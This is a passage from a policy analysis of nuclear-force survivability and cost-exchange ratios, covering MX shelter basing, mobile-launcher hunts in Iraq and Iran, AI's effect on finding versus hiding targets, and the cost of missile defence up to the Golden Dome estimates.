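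Pricing a whole cluster again gives an R of about 2.7. Destroying one MX takes 27 warheads, which cost about $216 million at $8 million each. Adding one MX costs about $80 million: 23 shelters at $2.6 million each, plus roughly $20 million for the missile and its support equipment.

These ratios are somewhat too favorable to the shelters. The $8 million includes the nuclear warhead, but the American costs leave out the warheads on the extra MX missiles because their price was secret. The Soviet Union also had a cheaper option than building new missiles, which was to fit more, smaller warheads to its largest one. That missile carried up to ten warheads and, by one estimate, might have carried 25 smaller ones. Soule and Davison put the American cost of offsetting each small warhead at $1.4 million to $1.8 million. They gave no Soviet price per warhead and judged only that Soviet costs would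 be similar or greater, which implies an R of around 1 or above.

The ratio also applies only at the margin. The Soviet Union had already paid, or would soon pay, for most of the 5,928 warheads in the base case, whether or not the United States built shelters. The United States had to spend about $30 billion on shelters and missiles before more than a few of its new warheads would survive. As in the missile defence case that Donohue described, the defender had to pay to reach the margin, but this time the marginal costs favoured the defender.

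A favourable R would not necessarily have stopped the Soviet Union either. Soule and Davison pointed out that it had probably spent more on air defences than the United States had spent on getting bombers past them, and had kept spending. Its missile factories were already running, and its leaders might have thought the ability to destroy American missiles was worth a high price.

The Pentagon also claimed that the Soviet Union would have to use six to ten warheads for every MX warhead it destroyed. This is hard to reconcile with the layout, since using 27 warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten is a ratio of 2.7 to 1. OTA added that the Soviet Union might accept such a poor exchange if it had warheads to spare and could eliminate the whole American land-based force.

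### If the attacker learns which shelters are full

All these figures assume that the Soviet Union can't tell a full shelter from an empty one. If it could, it would need about 1.2 warheads per missile instead of 27, and R would fall from 2.7 to about 0.12. Two warheads on each occupied shelter, 400 in all, would destroy all but four or five of the missiles, and the 4,400 empty shelters would have no effect on the attack.

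A weak shelter puts one missile at risk, but a method of detecting missiles that works on one cluster probably works on all 200. If leaked information lets the attacker rule out even half the shelters in a cluster, the number of warheads needed to destroy the missile there falls by half, to between 13 and 14.

The Air Force called its efforts to hide which shelters held missiles "preservation of location uncertainty". A decoy has to imitate a missile's weight, heat, magnetism and radio signals. In the system Soule and Davison studied, empty shelters would hold metal rods as heavy as a missile, use as much electricity as full ones and send the same fault signals at random times. Trucks would visit every shelter and pretend to unload a missile. Repair crews would visit empty shelters and behave exactly as they did at full ones.

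Soule and Davison's $34.7 billion total included more than $900 million for countermeasures, not counting the pretend visits. That was under 3 per cent, but secrecy also raised the price of other equipment. Carter's plan used trucks that hid their load and could carry either a launcher or a decoy of the same weight. By late 1980, according to the General Accounting Office, the truck was designed to be 201 feet long and weigh about 1.6 million pounds loaded. The Air Force wanted 204 of them at about $8 million each.

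The Air Force would also have to continue this work for as long as the system existed, because new sensors would require new countermeasures. Soule and Davison thought the United States might get little or no warning that the Soviet Union had learned to find the missiles. OTA considered the secrecy achievable but regarded it as a new technology that needed testing with real equipment, and it expected some doubt to remain even after testing. The Soviet Union would have had doubts too, since it would be risking nuclear war on its own conclusions about where the missiles were. But, as with silos, the United States couldn't measure those doubts or count on them to last.

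### Defending only the occupied shelters

Secrecy also makes a small missile defence much more useful. A defender that knows which shelters are full can ignore every warhead aimed at an empty one. The attacker doesn't know which shelters the defender will protect, so it has to plan for a defence at every one.

Soule and Davison give an example with 40 shelters, two missiles and 20 Soviet warheads that never fail. The attack destroys half the shelters and, on average, one missile. If the Soviet Union adds 20 warheads, the United States can restore the odds by building 40 more shelters. It can also buy two interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and use them only to defend the two occupied shelters. On average, the interceptors stop one warhead and save one missile, which offsets the 20 added warheads. The other 39 warheads destroy 39 shelters, 38 of them empty.

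The Army proposed a system of this kind for the MX, called LoADS, for Low Altitude Defense System. It would hide a radar and nuclear-armed interceptors in one shelter of each cluster, disguised to look like a missile or a decoy from outside. The unit would probably shoot down the first warhead aimed at the MX. Because the Soviet Union wouldn't know which shelter held the MX, it would have to aim two warheads at each of the 23. Destroying one missile would then take 46 arriving warheads instead of 23, or about 54 instead of 27 at 85 per cent effectiveness.

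OTA estimated that LoADS would add $10 billion to $15 billion to the system's cost, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for the extra shelters and missiles needed to meet the same 1990 threat. If the money bought one unit for each of 200 clusters, each unit would cost $50 million to $75 million and would force the Soviet Union to spend about $216 million on 27 more warheads. R would be roughly 3 to 4, a little better than for shelters. The Congressional Budget Office found a smaller advantage. Its cheapest mix for that threat would cost $44 billion to develop and build with LoADS and $49 billion without.

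The savings came with more ways for the plan to fail. The Air Force would have to hide the defence unit as well as the missile, which would be harder because a working radar, unlike a decoy, can't take whatever form suits the disguise. The unit would also have to keep operating close to nuclear explosions, which no equipment that complex had ever had to do. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned mobile defences, so the United States would have had to renegotiate the treaty or leave it. If the Soviet Union had then built its own defences, the United States might have needed more surviving warheads to get through them.

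### Objections to the shelters

The shelters might have encouraged the Soviet Union to build more warheads, which it could then have used against air bases or cities instead of the shelters. Schelling's warning about counting an enemy's costs as gains applies here, because the United States could have spent less on shelters than the Soviet Union spent on warheads and still faced a larger arsenal. OTA suggested that a large, fast building programme might instead convince the Soviet Union that adding warheads was pointless. The United States would then have paid for thousands of shelters before learning that it did not need them.

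Arms control required the United States to show the Soviet Union how many missiles it had without showing where they were. The Air Force planned to assemble missiles in the open, where satellites could count them, and to move them into the clusters along special roads past earth barriers that it couldn't open unnoticed. Each shelter would have two hatches in its roof, under five feet of soil. Crews would uncover them at least once a year so that satellites could look inside. The General Accounting Office reported that the barriers, hatches and similar features would cost about $1 billion. It thought some were unnecessary because the controlled assembly should already prevent cheating.

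The United States also needed to know how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Neither the existing treaty nor SALT II limited missiles in storage, and a newspaper had reported a Soviet reserve of 1,000. Soule and Davison calculated that about 1,000 unexpected warheads would cut the surviving American warheads in their base case from 1,000 to about 500. Building 11,000 shelters instead of 5,500 would protect against 4,500 unexpected warheads and cost up to $14 billion more.

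R doesn't include the shelters' effects on the land and the people living there. Construction would disturb about 200 square miles directly, but OTA thought that in such a dry region the damage could spread and ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland. The work might draw as many as 250,000 people, including builders and their families, into thinly populated valleys. Residents would also be living in a target area. OTA estimated that adding the shelters to a wider Soviet attack on American nuclear forces would probably raise the number of deaths from fallout by between less than one million and five million.

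### Why Reagan dropped the plan

*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981) reports that Ronald Reagan challenged the plan during his 1980 campaign, apparently because of its social and environmental effects, cost and complexity. The Air Force and the congressional Armed Services Committees still supported it. Opposition grew in the two states that would have housed it, and in May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church came out against it.

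By September the leading alternative was a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. Medalia considered its chances of surviving a determined attack very poor, and the calculation supports his view. An attack with 2,000 warheads would leave 126 missiles under Carter's plan but about two under the smaller version. The smaller version had half as many missiles, but its shelters were few enough for the Soviet Union to aim two warheads at each.

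Reagan rejected all versions of the shelters on 2 October. He said the Soviet Union could build more missiles, faster and just as cheaply, however many shelters the United States built. Soule and Davison's estimates contradict his claim about cost if the Soviet Union had to build new missiles, but he may have been right if it could fit smaller warheads to existing ones.

He had a stronger case on speed. The Soviet Union was deploying about 125 multiple-warhead missiles a year, or 1,250 warheads at ten per missile. The Air Force planned to build about 1,150 shelters a year and would start years behind. OTA reported that the Air Force could raise the rate to 2,000 by spending an extra $400 million at the start, partly on cement factories. But the government would have had to decide by 1983 or 1984, before it could know how many warheads the Soviet Union would have in 1990.

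OTA found five feasible ways to base the MX but recommended none of them: shelters, shelters with LoADS, silos with a policy of launching before Soviet warheads arrived, small submarines, and aircraft. None would provide many survivable missiles much before 1990. Keeping 100 missiles safe from the Soviet forces that SALT II would have allowed would cost roughly $40 billion with undefended shelters, submarines or aircraft. If the Soviet Union kept adding warheads during the 1990s, the shelters could cost as much as $80 billion. OTA expected no such increase for submarines, because extra warheads are of little use against a target the attacker can't find.

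## Mobility: when the attacker must search

An attacker with enough warheads can hit every shelter in a missile field, because the shelters don't move. A launcher on a truck, an aircraft in flight or a submarine at sea may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. The attacker can blanket the whole area the target could have reached, or find the target and strike before it moves again. How much mobility raises the cost-exchange ratio, R, depends on the cost of the cheaper option.

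### Blanketing the area

Suppose a launcher leaves its garrison when its crew learns of an attack, and the warheads arrive 30 minutes later. At 50 km/h it could be anywhere within 25 km, a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square kilometres. Dividing the larger area by the smaller gives about 70 warheads. With LR for the lethal radius, the formula is

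warheads needed ≈ (speed × time / LR)²

Circles can't cover an area without overlapping, so complete coverage takes about a fifth more warheads, and unreliable warheads raise the number further. But time matters most. If the launcher has only 15 minutes to move, the area shrinks to a quarter and about 17 warheads are enough. A launcher sturdy enough to survive at half the distance from the explosion quadruples the number the attacker needs, from about 70 warheads to about 280.

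Better guidance greatly weakened the case for silos, but it is almost useless against mobile targets because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. The attacker has to buy more warheads or bigger ones instead.

If each warhead costs $8 million, the top of Soule and Davison's range for Soviet missiles, 70 of them cost $560 million. If adding a launcher and its missile costs the defender $50 million, R is about 11. With half the warning, R is 2.7. But a barrage destroys everything in the area, so if ten launchers leave the same garrison and scatter over the same circle, the same 70 warheads destroy them all at $56 million each, and R falls to 1.1. An eleventh launcher there would not raise the attacker's cost. To raise it, the defender has to open another garrison elsewhere.

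Roads and terrain also reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs. A heavy launcher can't cross a marsh or a weak bridge, and off the road it may move at half the speed, which has the same effect as halving the warning. If only three straight roads lead out of the garrison, the launcher must be somewhere on 75 km of road. Each warhead covers about 6 km of it, so 13 are enough, and R for a single launcher drops from 11 to about 2. When the launcher is confined to these roads, halving the warning halves the number of warheads instead of quartering it. A dense network of side roads brings the number back up towards 70. Some missiles are too big for most roads. The MX was 71 feet long and weighed about 192,000 pounds, and OTA concluded that its size made road-mobile basing infeasible.

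In half an hour at 800 km/h, an aircraft could reach an area 256 times as large as the launcher's. Medalia considered it essentially impossible to destroy most of a dispersed fleet with a random barrage. OTA calculated that the Soviet Union would have to barrage the entire central United States, which would take many more missiles than it had.

However, the formula applies only after the target has left its base. Until then the base is an ordinary aim point, and OTA's aircraft would survive only if they took off immediately on warning of missiles from Soviet submarines. Keeping them in the air continuously would end their dependence on warning, but OTA put the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion, including ten years of operation, about twice its estimate for aircraft waiting on runways. The aircraft would still need to land and refuel, and if Soviet missiles destroyed the airfields where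 they could do so, the president would have to use their missiles within five or six hours or lose them. Building up to 4,600 extra airfields would cost another $10 billion to $30 billion, and OTA thought that by the 1990s the Soviet Union could have enough warheads to attack those too.

### Finding the target before it moves

Searching takes fewer weapons than a barrage but involves more steps. The attacker has to detect that something is there, identify it as a launcher and not a lorry or a decoy, track it until a weapon arrives, and then hit it. The chance of destroying the launcher is the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, multiplied together:

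chance of a kill = detect × identify × track × strike

If each of the four steps works 80 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys the launcher 41 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the figure is 6 per cent. Raising one step from 80 to 100 per cent increases the overall success rate only to 51 per cent. A defender who cuts any one step to 10 per cent keeps the overall rate below 10 per cent, however well the attacker performs the others. The defender can therefore concentrate on whichever step is cheapest to disrupt.

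A mobile launcher reveals its position every time it fires, so the attacker may get many attempts to destroy it. If the launcher runs a 10 per cent risk of being destroyed each time, its chance of surviving ten launches is 35 per cent. Mobility therefore suits a force that has to fire once, such as a nuclear force kept for retaliation, better than one that has to keep firing for weeks.

The outcome also depends on how many targets the defender needs to survive. *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, RAND, 2001) describes the American effort to stop North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. By one estimate, North Vietnam's forces in the South needed as few as 15 trucks a day. American aircraft flew up to 450 sorties a day against the trail, but Rosenau thinks 15 trucks would almost certainly still have got through.

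Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, points out that a government trying to disarm a nuclear rival in a "splendid first strike" would have to find all of the rival's weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would destroy all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time.

### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

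On 18 January 1991, a day after the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel, and later at Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Scuds were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, which Iraq had modified for longer range. American planners knew of 28 fixed launchers in western Iraq and guessed that there were 36 mobile ones, an estimate the Pentagon later thought too low. Iraq had dispersed the mobile launchers before the war and fired only from those. According to Rosenau, the fixed sites that the coalition bombed on the first night were decoys.

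Scud launches were often easy to detect. Iraqi crews fired mostly at night, and a British sergeant recalled seeing the fireball from 30 miles away across flat desert. Identifying the launchers was much harder, because they looked like lorries on radar and infrared sensors, and Iraq also had convincing decoys, some of them East German. The Air Force's survey of the war, quoted in Frontline's *weapons*, found that crews of orbiting aircraft saw 42 Scud launches but could find the target well enough to release a weapon in only eight cases.

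The longer a launcher had been moving, the larger the area an aircraft had to search. A Pentagon study, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, calculated that a launcher could move five miles in ten minutes, leaving an aircraft 78 square miles to search. American and British special forces on the ground could get closer, but Rosenau reports that aircraft took 50 minutes or more to attack a target after the ground teams found it. By then, a launcher moving at the same speed could be anywhere in nearly 2,000 square miles. Iraqi crews had also cut the time they needed to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to less than 30.

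*Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 2,493 coalition sorties against Scud targets. The Air Force survey counted roughly 1,500 strikes, including attacks on factories and storage sites. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the survey's judgement that most, and possibly all, of the 100 reported hits were on decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled launchers.

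During the war, American commanders announced that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, according to a later account in Time. Iraq said it had lost none. United Nations inspectors found no evidence to disprove Iraq's claim, and by one count 19 launchers remained after the war. The survey allowed that aircraft might have destroyed a few.

The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the next 36 days, or 1.5 a day. Rosenau doubts that the ground teams contributed much to this decline. They searched only the west, from which Iraq fired at Israel, yet after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at about the same rate. Launches also rose again in the final week. This comparison does not show how much the aircraft achieved, because aircraft patrolled both areas.

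At an illustrative $50,000 per sortie, the 2,493 sorties cost about $125 million. If they destroyed ten launchers, the cost per launcher destroyed was $12.5 million, probably several times the price of a modified lorry. If they destroyed none, this evidence sets no upper limit on R. These figures leave out the political purpose of the sorties. Washington feared that Israel would enter the war and drive the Arab states out of the coalition, and Rosenau argues that the visible effort to find the Scuds helped persuade Israel to stay out.

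### The hunts for Iranian launchers

Israel had better sensors and could keep drones waiting overhead during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. On the fourth day its military claimed to have destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total, and by the end it claimed about half. Iran fired fewer missiles as the war went on, which could be because it had lost launchers or because crews were hiding or saving missiles. Outsiders could not count the remaining launchers because Iran, unlike Iraq after its defeat, did not have to admit inspectors.

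The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. The Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets of all kinds in five weeks. President Trump said on 9 March that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense". On 8 April, after a ceasefire, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign had left Iran's military "combat ineffective for years to come".

American and allied intelligence agencies reached a different conclusion. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that Iran had dispersed its launchers across the country and kept moving them between sites. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that many of the places the attackers hit probably held decoys, and that Iranian crews sometimes got launchers from damaged underground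 sites working again within hours.

In May the New York Times reported a more specific American estimate. According to Ynetnews' *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*, Iran still had about 70 per cent of both its mobile launchers and its pre-war missiles, and had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities. American forces had often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside, partly because they were short of bombs that could penetrate deeply enough.

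The White House rejected the estimate and called anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military "delusional". The 70 per cent figure comes from unnamed officials describing secret documents, but in April the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress on the record that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones despite its losses.

If the May estimate is right, this hunt did much better than the one in 1991 but still left Iran far from disarmed. Some Western officials thought two or three more weeks of strikes would be enough to disarm it, though others considered that optimistic. If five weeks removed 30 per cent of the launchers and the attackers had kept destroying the same proportion of the remainder each week, three more weeks would have left about 57 per cent. Getting down to 10 per cent would have taken more than six months in all. The real rate could have been higher,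 since the 70 per cent remaining includes launchers that Iran recovered during the ceasefire, or lower, since attackers usually destroy the easiest targets first.

Later reports give estimates of Iran's missiles rather than its launchers. According to Ben Ari (2026), writing in Hebrew for Ynet, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the pre-war stock. Months after the campaign, the estimate still had a range of a thousand missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* notes that officials found the exact number hard to track.

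### Why submarines are the strongest case

A submarine doesn't have to wait for warning, because it may have left port weeks before an attack and it stays hidden until it fires. Suppose it travels at 10 km/h and a nuclear weapon can destroy it from 5 km away. After one day it could be anywhere in a half-circle of sea of about 90,000 square kilometres, and the attacker would need over 1,100 weapons to cover that area. After ten days in open ocean, the attacker would need over 110,000, about nine times the number of nuclear warheads that exist.

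The attacker has to search for submarines through seawater, which blocks radar and absorbs most light within a few hundred metres. Navies therefore depend mainly on sound, and a slow, quiet submarine makes very little. Because these searches rarely detect anything, the defender needs few lorries or decoys to confuse them.

OTA judged that MX missiles on small submarines, 1,000 to 1,500 miles off the American coast, would be highly survivable. The first few submarines would be safe as soon as they went to sea, which wasn't true of the first shelters. OTA found no scientific basis for predicting a breakthrough in detection but couldn't rule one out. A method that found the new submarines might also find the Poseidon and Trident submarines the United States already relied on. Submarines in port are as easy to find as any other ship, and losing a submarine means losing all its missiles.

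### Whether AI favours finders or hiders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might end the protection that mobility gives, by pinpointing all of a rival's hardened mobile launchers and by revealing its submarines in a "transparent ocean". The paper presents both as possibilities, not forecasts, and the same paragraph mentions a "fog of war machine" that would use AI to deceive an enemy.

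*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, summarises other analysts' case for how software might help find mobile launchers. Software could combine images, radar and intercepted signals faster than people can, learn where launchers tend to go, and direct swarms of reconnaissance drones. If it had cut the 50-minute delay in the Scud hunt to ten minutes, the area a launcher could have reached would have been one twenty-fifth as large.

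Geist thinks AI may help the hider at least as much as the finder. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) introduced the idea of "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and real movements to make an enemy's data misleading or meaningless. The hider starts with an advantage because it has complete data on its own forces and can test its disguises against that data, while the finder has to learn from whatever the hider lets it see.

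A January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues), recommends that the American military use more mass and more deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives examples from the report, such as moving troops when no satellite is overhead. The report is not independent support for Geist, since RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists it among his publications.

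Geist also makes a mathematical argument that combining many uncertain sensor readings into one picture of the battlefield is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and the time required can grow much faster than the amount of data. Adding sensors can therefore provide better information but also make the calculation harder.

Lin notes two limits to this argument. It applies to the worst cases, which a commander may never meet. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less time to find. Delivery companies, for example, plan routes every day even though finding the best route is NP-hard. A finder doesn't need a perfect picture of the battlefield if a rough one shows where the launchers are.

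Geist's point about information is more persuasive. No amount of computing can recover a signal that no sensor recorded, or guarantee that a recorded one came from a real launcher. The ocean can become transparent only if submarines leave a trace that affordable sensors can pick up over millions of square kilometres. AI could then find that trace in noisy data, even if it is faint.

On land, AI could help both attacker and defender without changing the attacker's chance of finding a launcher. If AI raises the chance of detecting a launcher from 30 to 90 per cent, but better decoys cut the chance of identifying it once detected from 90 to 30 per cent, the attacker still finds it 27 per cent of the time. The effect on R then depends on whether the sensors cost more than the decoys.

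*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese army already trains soldiers to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI. The training reflects what the army expects but doesn't show whether the tricks work.

Predictions that hiding would stop working have been wrong before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth, yet decoys in Iran were still attracting bombs in 2026. But past wars tested only the AI of their time, and progress since then could help finders more than hiders.

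Geist and Blumenthal warn that better deception may leave governments unable to judge how strong they are relative to their rivals. A hider could believe itself safe after the finder had learned to see through its decoys. A finder could also attack because it believed false information the hider had planted.

### What cannot move

Mobility does not protect large power plants, chip factories or gigawatt data centres. A gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so it needs heavy power lines or its own generating plant, and cooling equipment on the same scale. The machines in chip factories sit on floors designed to suppress vibration and would take months to move and recalibrate. Smaller amounts of computing could go on lorries, under the sea or into orbit, but satellites can photograph a gigawatt site throughout its construction.

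Half an hour's warning gives the staff of a building time to leave, but the building cannot move, so the area the attacker has to cover does not grow. The attacker can work out where to aim years in advance, so the owner has to stop the weapon on its way, limit the damage or be able to replace what it destroys.

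## Active defence: shooting down the attack

A city or a large factory can't move or hide, and hardening one is rarely practical. The defender can still try active defence, which means destroying incoming weapons before they arrive. Interceptors are expensive, and some miss. Each works only once, so the attacker can try to use them up.

### Leakage

Leakage is the share of incoming warheads that get past the defence. If an interceptor succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the defender fires two at each warhead, a warhead gets through only when both miss. That happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time. In general,

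leakage = (1 − success rate)^(interceptors per warhead)

If each interceptor costs $4 million, firing two at a warhead costs $8 million and stops 0.96 of a warhead on average, or $8.3 million per warhead stopped. The first interceptor stops 0.8 of a warhead, at $5 million per warhead stopped, and the second stops only another 0.16, at $25 million. A defender with time to see whether the first interceptor hits can hold the second back unless the first misses. Leakage is still 4 per cent, but the average cost per warhead stopped falls to $5 million.

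Whether a 4 per cent leakage rate is good enough depends on the type of warhead. If 100 conventional missiles are fired at an air base, about four will hit it, and the base will probably recover. If 100 nuclear warheads are heading for cities, the chance that none gets through is less than 2 per cent. Firing five interceptors at each warhead instead of two raises that chance to 97 per cent, at two and a half times the cost.

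The formula assumes that misses are independent. But if the radar is tracking a decoy, every interceptor will chase the decoy. If half of all misses come from a shared fault of this kind, two interceptors let through 11 per cent of warheads instead of 4, and leakage stays above 10 per cent however many the defender fires.

### Ten warheads on one missile

When the attacker adds a warhead, the defender has to add interceptors to keep the same assets safe. For missile defence, the cost-exchange ratio, R, is therefore the cost of adding a warhead divided by the cost of offsetting it.

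Suppose a missile with one warhead costs $10 million and the defender needs two $4 million interceptors to stop it. R is 1.25, so the exchange favours the defender. A larger missile costs $30 million and carries ten warheads. The defender now needs 20 interceptors, which cost $80 million, and R falls to 0.38. If the attacker replaces one of the ten warheads with ten convincing decoys, the defender has to fire 38 interceptors at 19 objects, and R falls to 0.2.

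Decoys work best in space, where a balloon travels as fast as a warhead. Air slows the balloon more, so a defender who waits until the objects enter the atmosphere can pick out the warheads. By then the defender has only about a minute left, and each interceptor can protect only the area around its own site.

The defender can also try to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and any decoys. One hit then destroys all of them. If two $4 million interceptors could do this, R for the $30 million ten-warhead missile would be 3.75 instead of 0.38. This is why defence planners have kept returning to the idea of basing interceptors in space, the only place from which interceptors could reach missiles rising from deep inside a large country.

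### Making sure no target is a bargain

An attacker can also concentrate its warheads. Suppose a country has ten cities and gives each one ten perfect interceptors. An enemy with 20 warheads could send two to each city and get none through, or send all 20 to one city and get ten through. To stop 20 warheads wherever they go, the country needs 200 interceptors. Each extra warhead then requires ten more interceptors, one per city. City locations are public, so the defender lacks the advantage it had in Carter's MX plan, where only the defender knew which shelters were worth defending.

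Defending every city equally wastes interceptors on small ones. Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Laboratories worked out a better allocation in the 1950s. The defender makes the number of warheads that the attacker needs to be sure of destroying a target proportional to the target's value. If the attacker needs ten warheads for a city with 1 per cent of the country's industry, it needs 20 for a city with 2 per cent. It then destroys an average of 0.1 per cent of the country's industry per warhead at either city, so it gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

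The defender also has to make each warhead sent to the same city equally unrewarding. With a price of ten, the first warhead should have a one-in-ten chance of getting through. The second matters only if the first failed, so its chance can be one in nine. The third's can be one in eight, and so on until the tenth meets no defence at all. With n for the price, the rule is

allowed leakage for warhead number i = 1 / (n − i + 1)

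Every warhead then adds the same one-tenth chance of destroying the city. The defender doesn't have to know how many are coming, and the attacker gains nothing from knowing the defender's plan.

If interceptors succeed 80 per cent of the time, forcing an attacker to use ten warheads for each target destroyed takes about 11 interceptors on average. Forcing the attacker to use 20 takes about 29, or 2.7 times as many, because the defender has to fire more interceptors at the early warheads.

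### The 1964 calculations

*Damage Limiting*, a January 1964 report to the Pentagon's research director, applied this method to American cities. It assumed that interceptors had an 80 per cent success rate and cost $1.25 million each, and that the radar and associated equipment cost $400 million for each defended area. To protect 30 areas against 400 Soviet missiles, the best mix was $12 billion of radars and $4.9 billion of interceptors, or about 3,900 of them. Under that design, each attacking missile would destroy on average about 0.055 per cent of the country's manufacturing capacity, whichever defended area it was aimed at. Destroying an area with 1.1 per cent of the capacity would therefore take 20 missiles.

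The Soviet Union's best reply was to attack undefended cities first. A $15.1 billion programme that defended 15 areas and included fallout shelters raised the share of industry surviving a 400-missile attack only from 37 to 45 per cent. If Soviet planners had attacked the most valuable cities first, up to 28 per cent more of American industry might have survived a smaller attack.

The defence also had to cover bombers. The more missiles it took to destroy a city, the more attractive it became to attack with aircraft instead, so missile defence alone would have been useless against a mixed attack. Adding short-range anti-aircraft missiles cost only 5 to 10 per cent as much as the missile defence.

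The report then calculated what the United States would have to spend to offset one more reliable Soviet missile, which it priced at $25 million.

| Share of American industry surviving | Cost of offsetting one more missile | R |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 0.31 |
| 60% | $140 million | 0.18 |
| 70% | $260 million | 0.10 |
| 80% | $500 million | 0.05 |

R falls as the goal rises because the defender must protect less valuable areas and allow less leakage at the others. With a similar system, the Soviet Union would also have had to spend $750 million to offset one more $30 million American missile while keeping 80 per cent of its industry.

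These ratios are worse than those in Kent's wider study because they leave out attacks on Soviet missiles before launch. *Damage Limiting* found that including such attacks brought R to about 1.1 at 50 to 70 per cent survival. That result depended on the Soviet Union keeping three missiles at each aim point. With one per aim point, R fell to between 0.33 and 0.56. The result also depended on the United States being able to find the extra missiles, since only interceptors and shelters could limit the damage from submarines.

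### Multiple warheads and the 1972 treaty

The 1964 calculations assumed that each Soviet missile carried one warhead, plus ten decoys or other objects if it was aimed at a defended city. In 1970 the United States began deploying a Minuteman missile with three warheads that it could aim at separate targets, partly to overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Adding a warhead no longer required a new missile and silo, so the numerator of R fell while the price of an interceptor stayed the same.

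The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. At two interceptors per warhead, 100 interceptors could engage 50 warheads, the load of five ten-warhead missiles. Neither side therefore had to worry about the other's defences when deciding how many missiles to build. If both had built large defences at the ratios in the table, each could have offset the other's defences for a fraction of what they cost, and both would have been poorer and no safer. The United States opened its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

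The treaty left in place the multiple warheads that had helped make defence so unpromising. The accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries kept adding warheads, and by the end of the decade the Soviet ones threatened the silos that the MX was supposed to replace.

### The case that defence would win on cost

The Heritage Foundation's 1985 paper accepted that the ratio may have favoured the attacker in the late 1960s, but argued that technology had since reversed it. A $3,000 personal computer could do the work of a mainframe that had cost $5 million twenty years earlier. Missile defence depended heavily on computing, sensors and communications, which were all getting cheaper. Missiles were a mature technology with less room to improve, and the paper claimed that engineers had already achieved 97 per cent of the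 possible gain in accuracy.

It also argued that each Soviet countermeasure would be expensive. Faster-burning engines could cut the time available to hit a rising missile from 3–5 minutes to 1–2 minutes, but they needed more fuel, which left less room for warheads. Shielding against lasers also added weight, and balloon decoys needed heaters and small jets to imitate warheads. The Soviet Union would have to replace most of its missiles, and the paper estimated that this would take at least ten years from the time the Soviets learned what the United States was building.

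The point about existing missiles is a good one, because if a defence makes them obsolete, the attacker has to pay for a new force and its past spending no longer helps it. But the Soviet Union needed new missiles only if the American system worked as planned. The paper conceded that no one could yet estimate the cost ratio for one of the more formidable countermeasures, ground-based lasers that could blind or destroy the satellites. Cheaper electronics have also helped attackers, who can now put accurate guidance in a drone.

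### Why most space interceptors are out of range

President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later renamed Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system fitting his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for 60 per cent of the total. CBO's design has 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles at once.

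The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation of why the system needs so many interceptors. An interceptor has three to five minutes to reach a missile while the missile's engines are burning, so it has to orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometres. At that height it can't stay above one place, and it spends nearly all its time too far from the launch site to reach a missile. If the defence needs two shots at each of ten missiles, 20 interceptors must always be in range, which requires 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in range.

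Thin air at that height also drags the satellites down, so each lasts about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. With operating costs, the space layer costs $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once.

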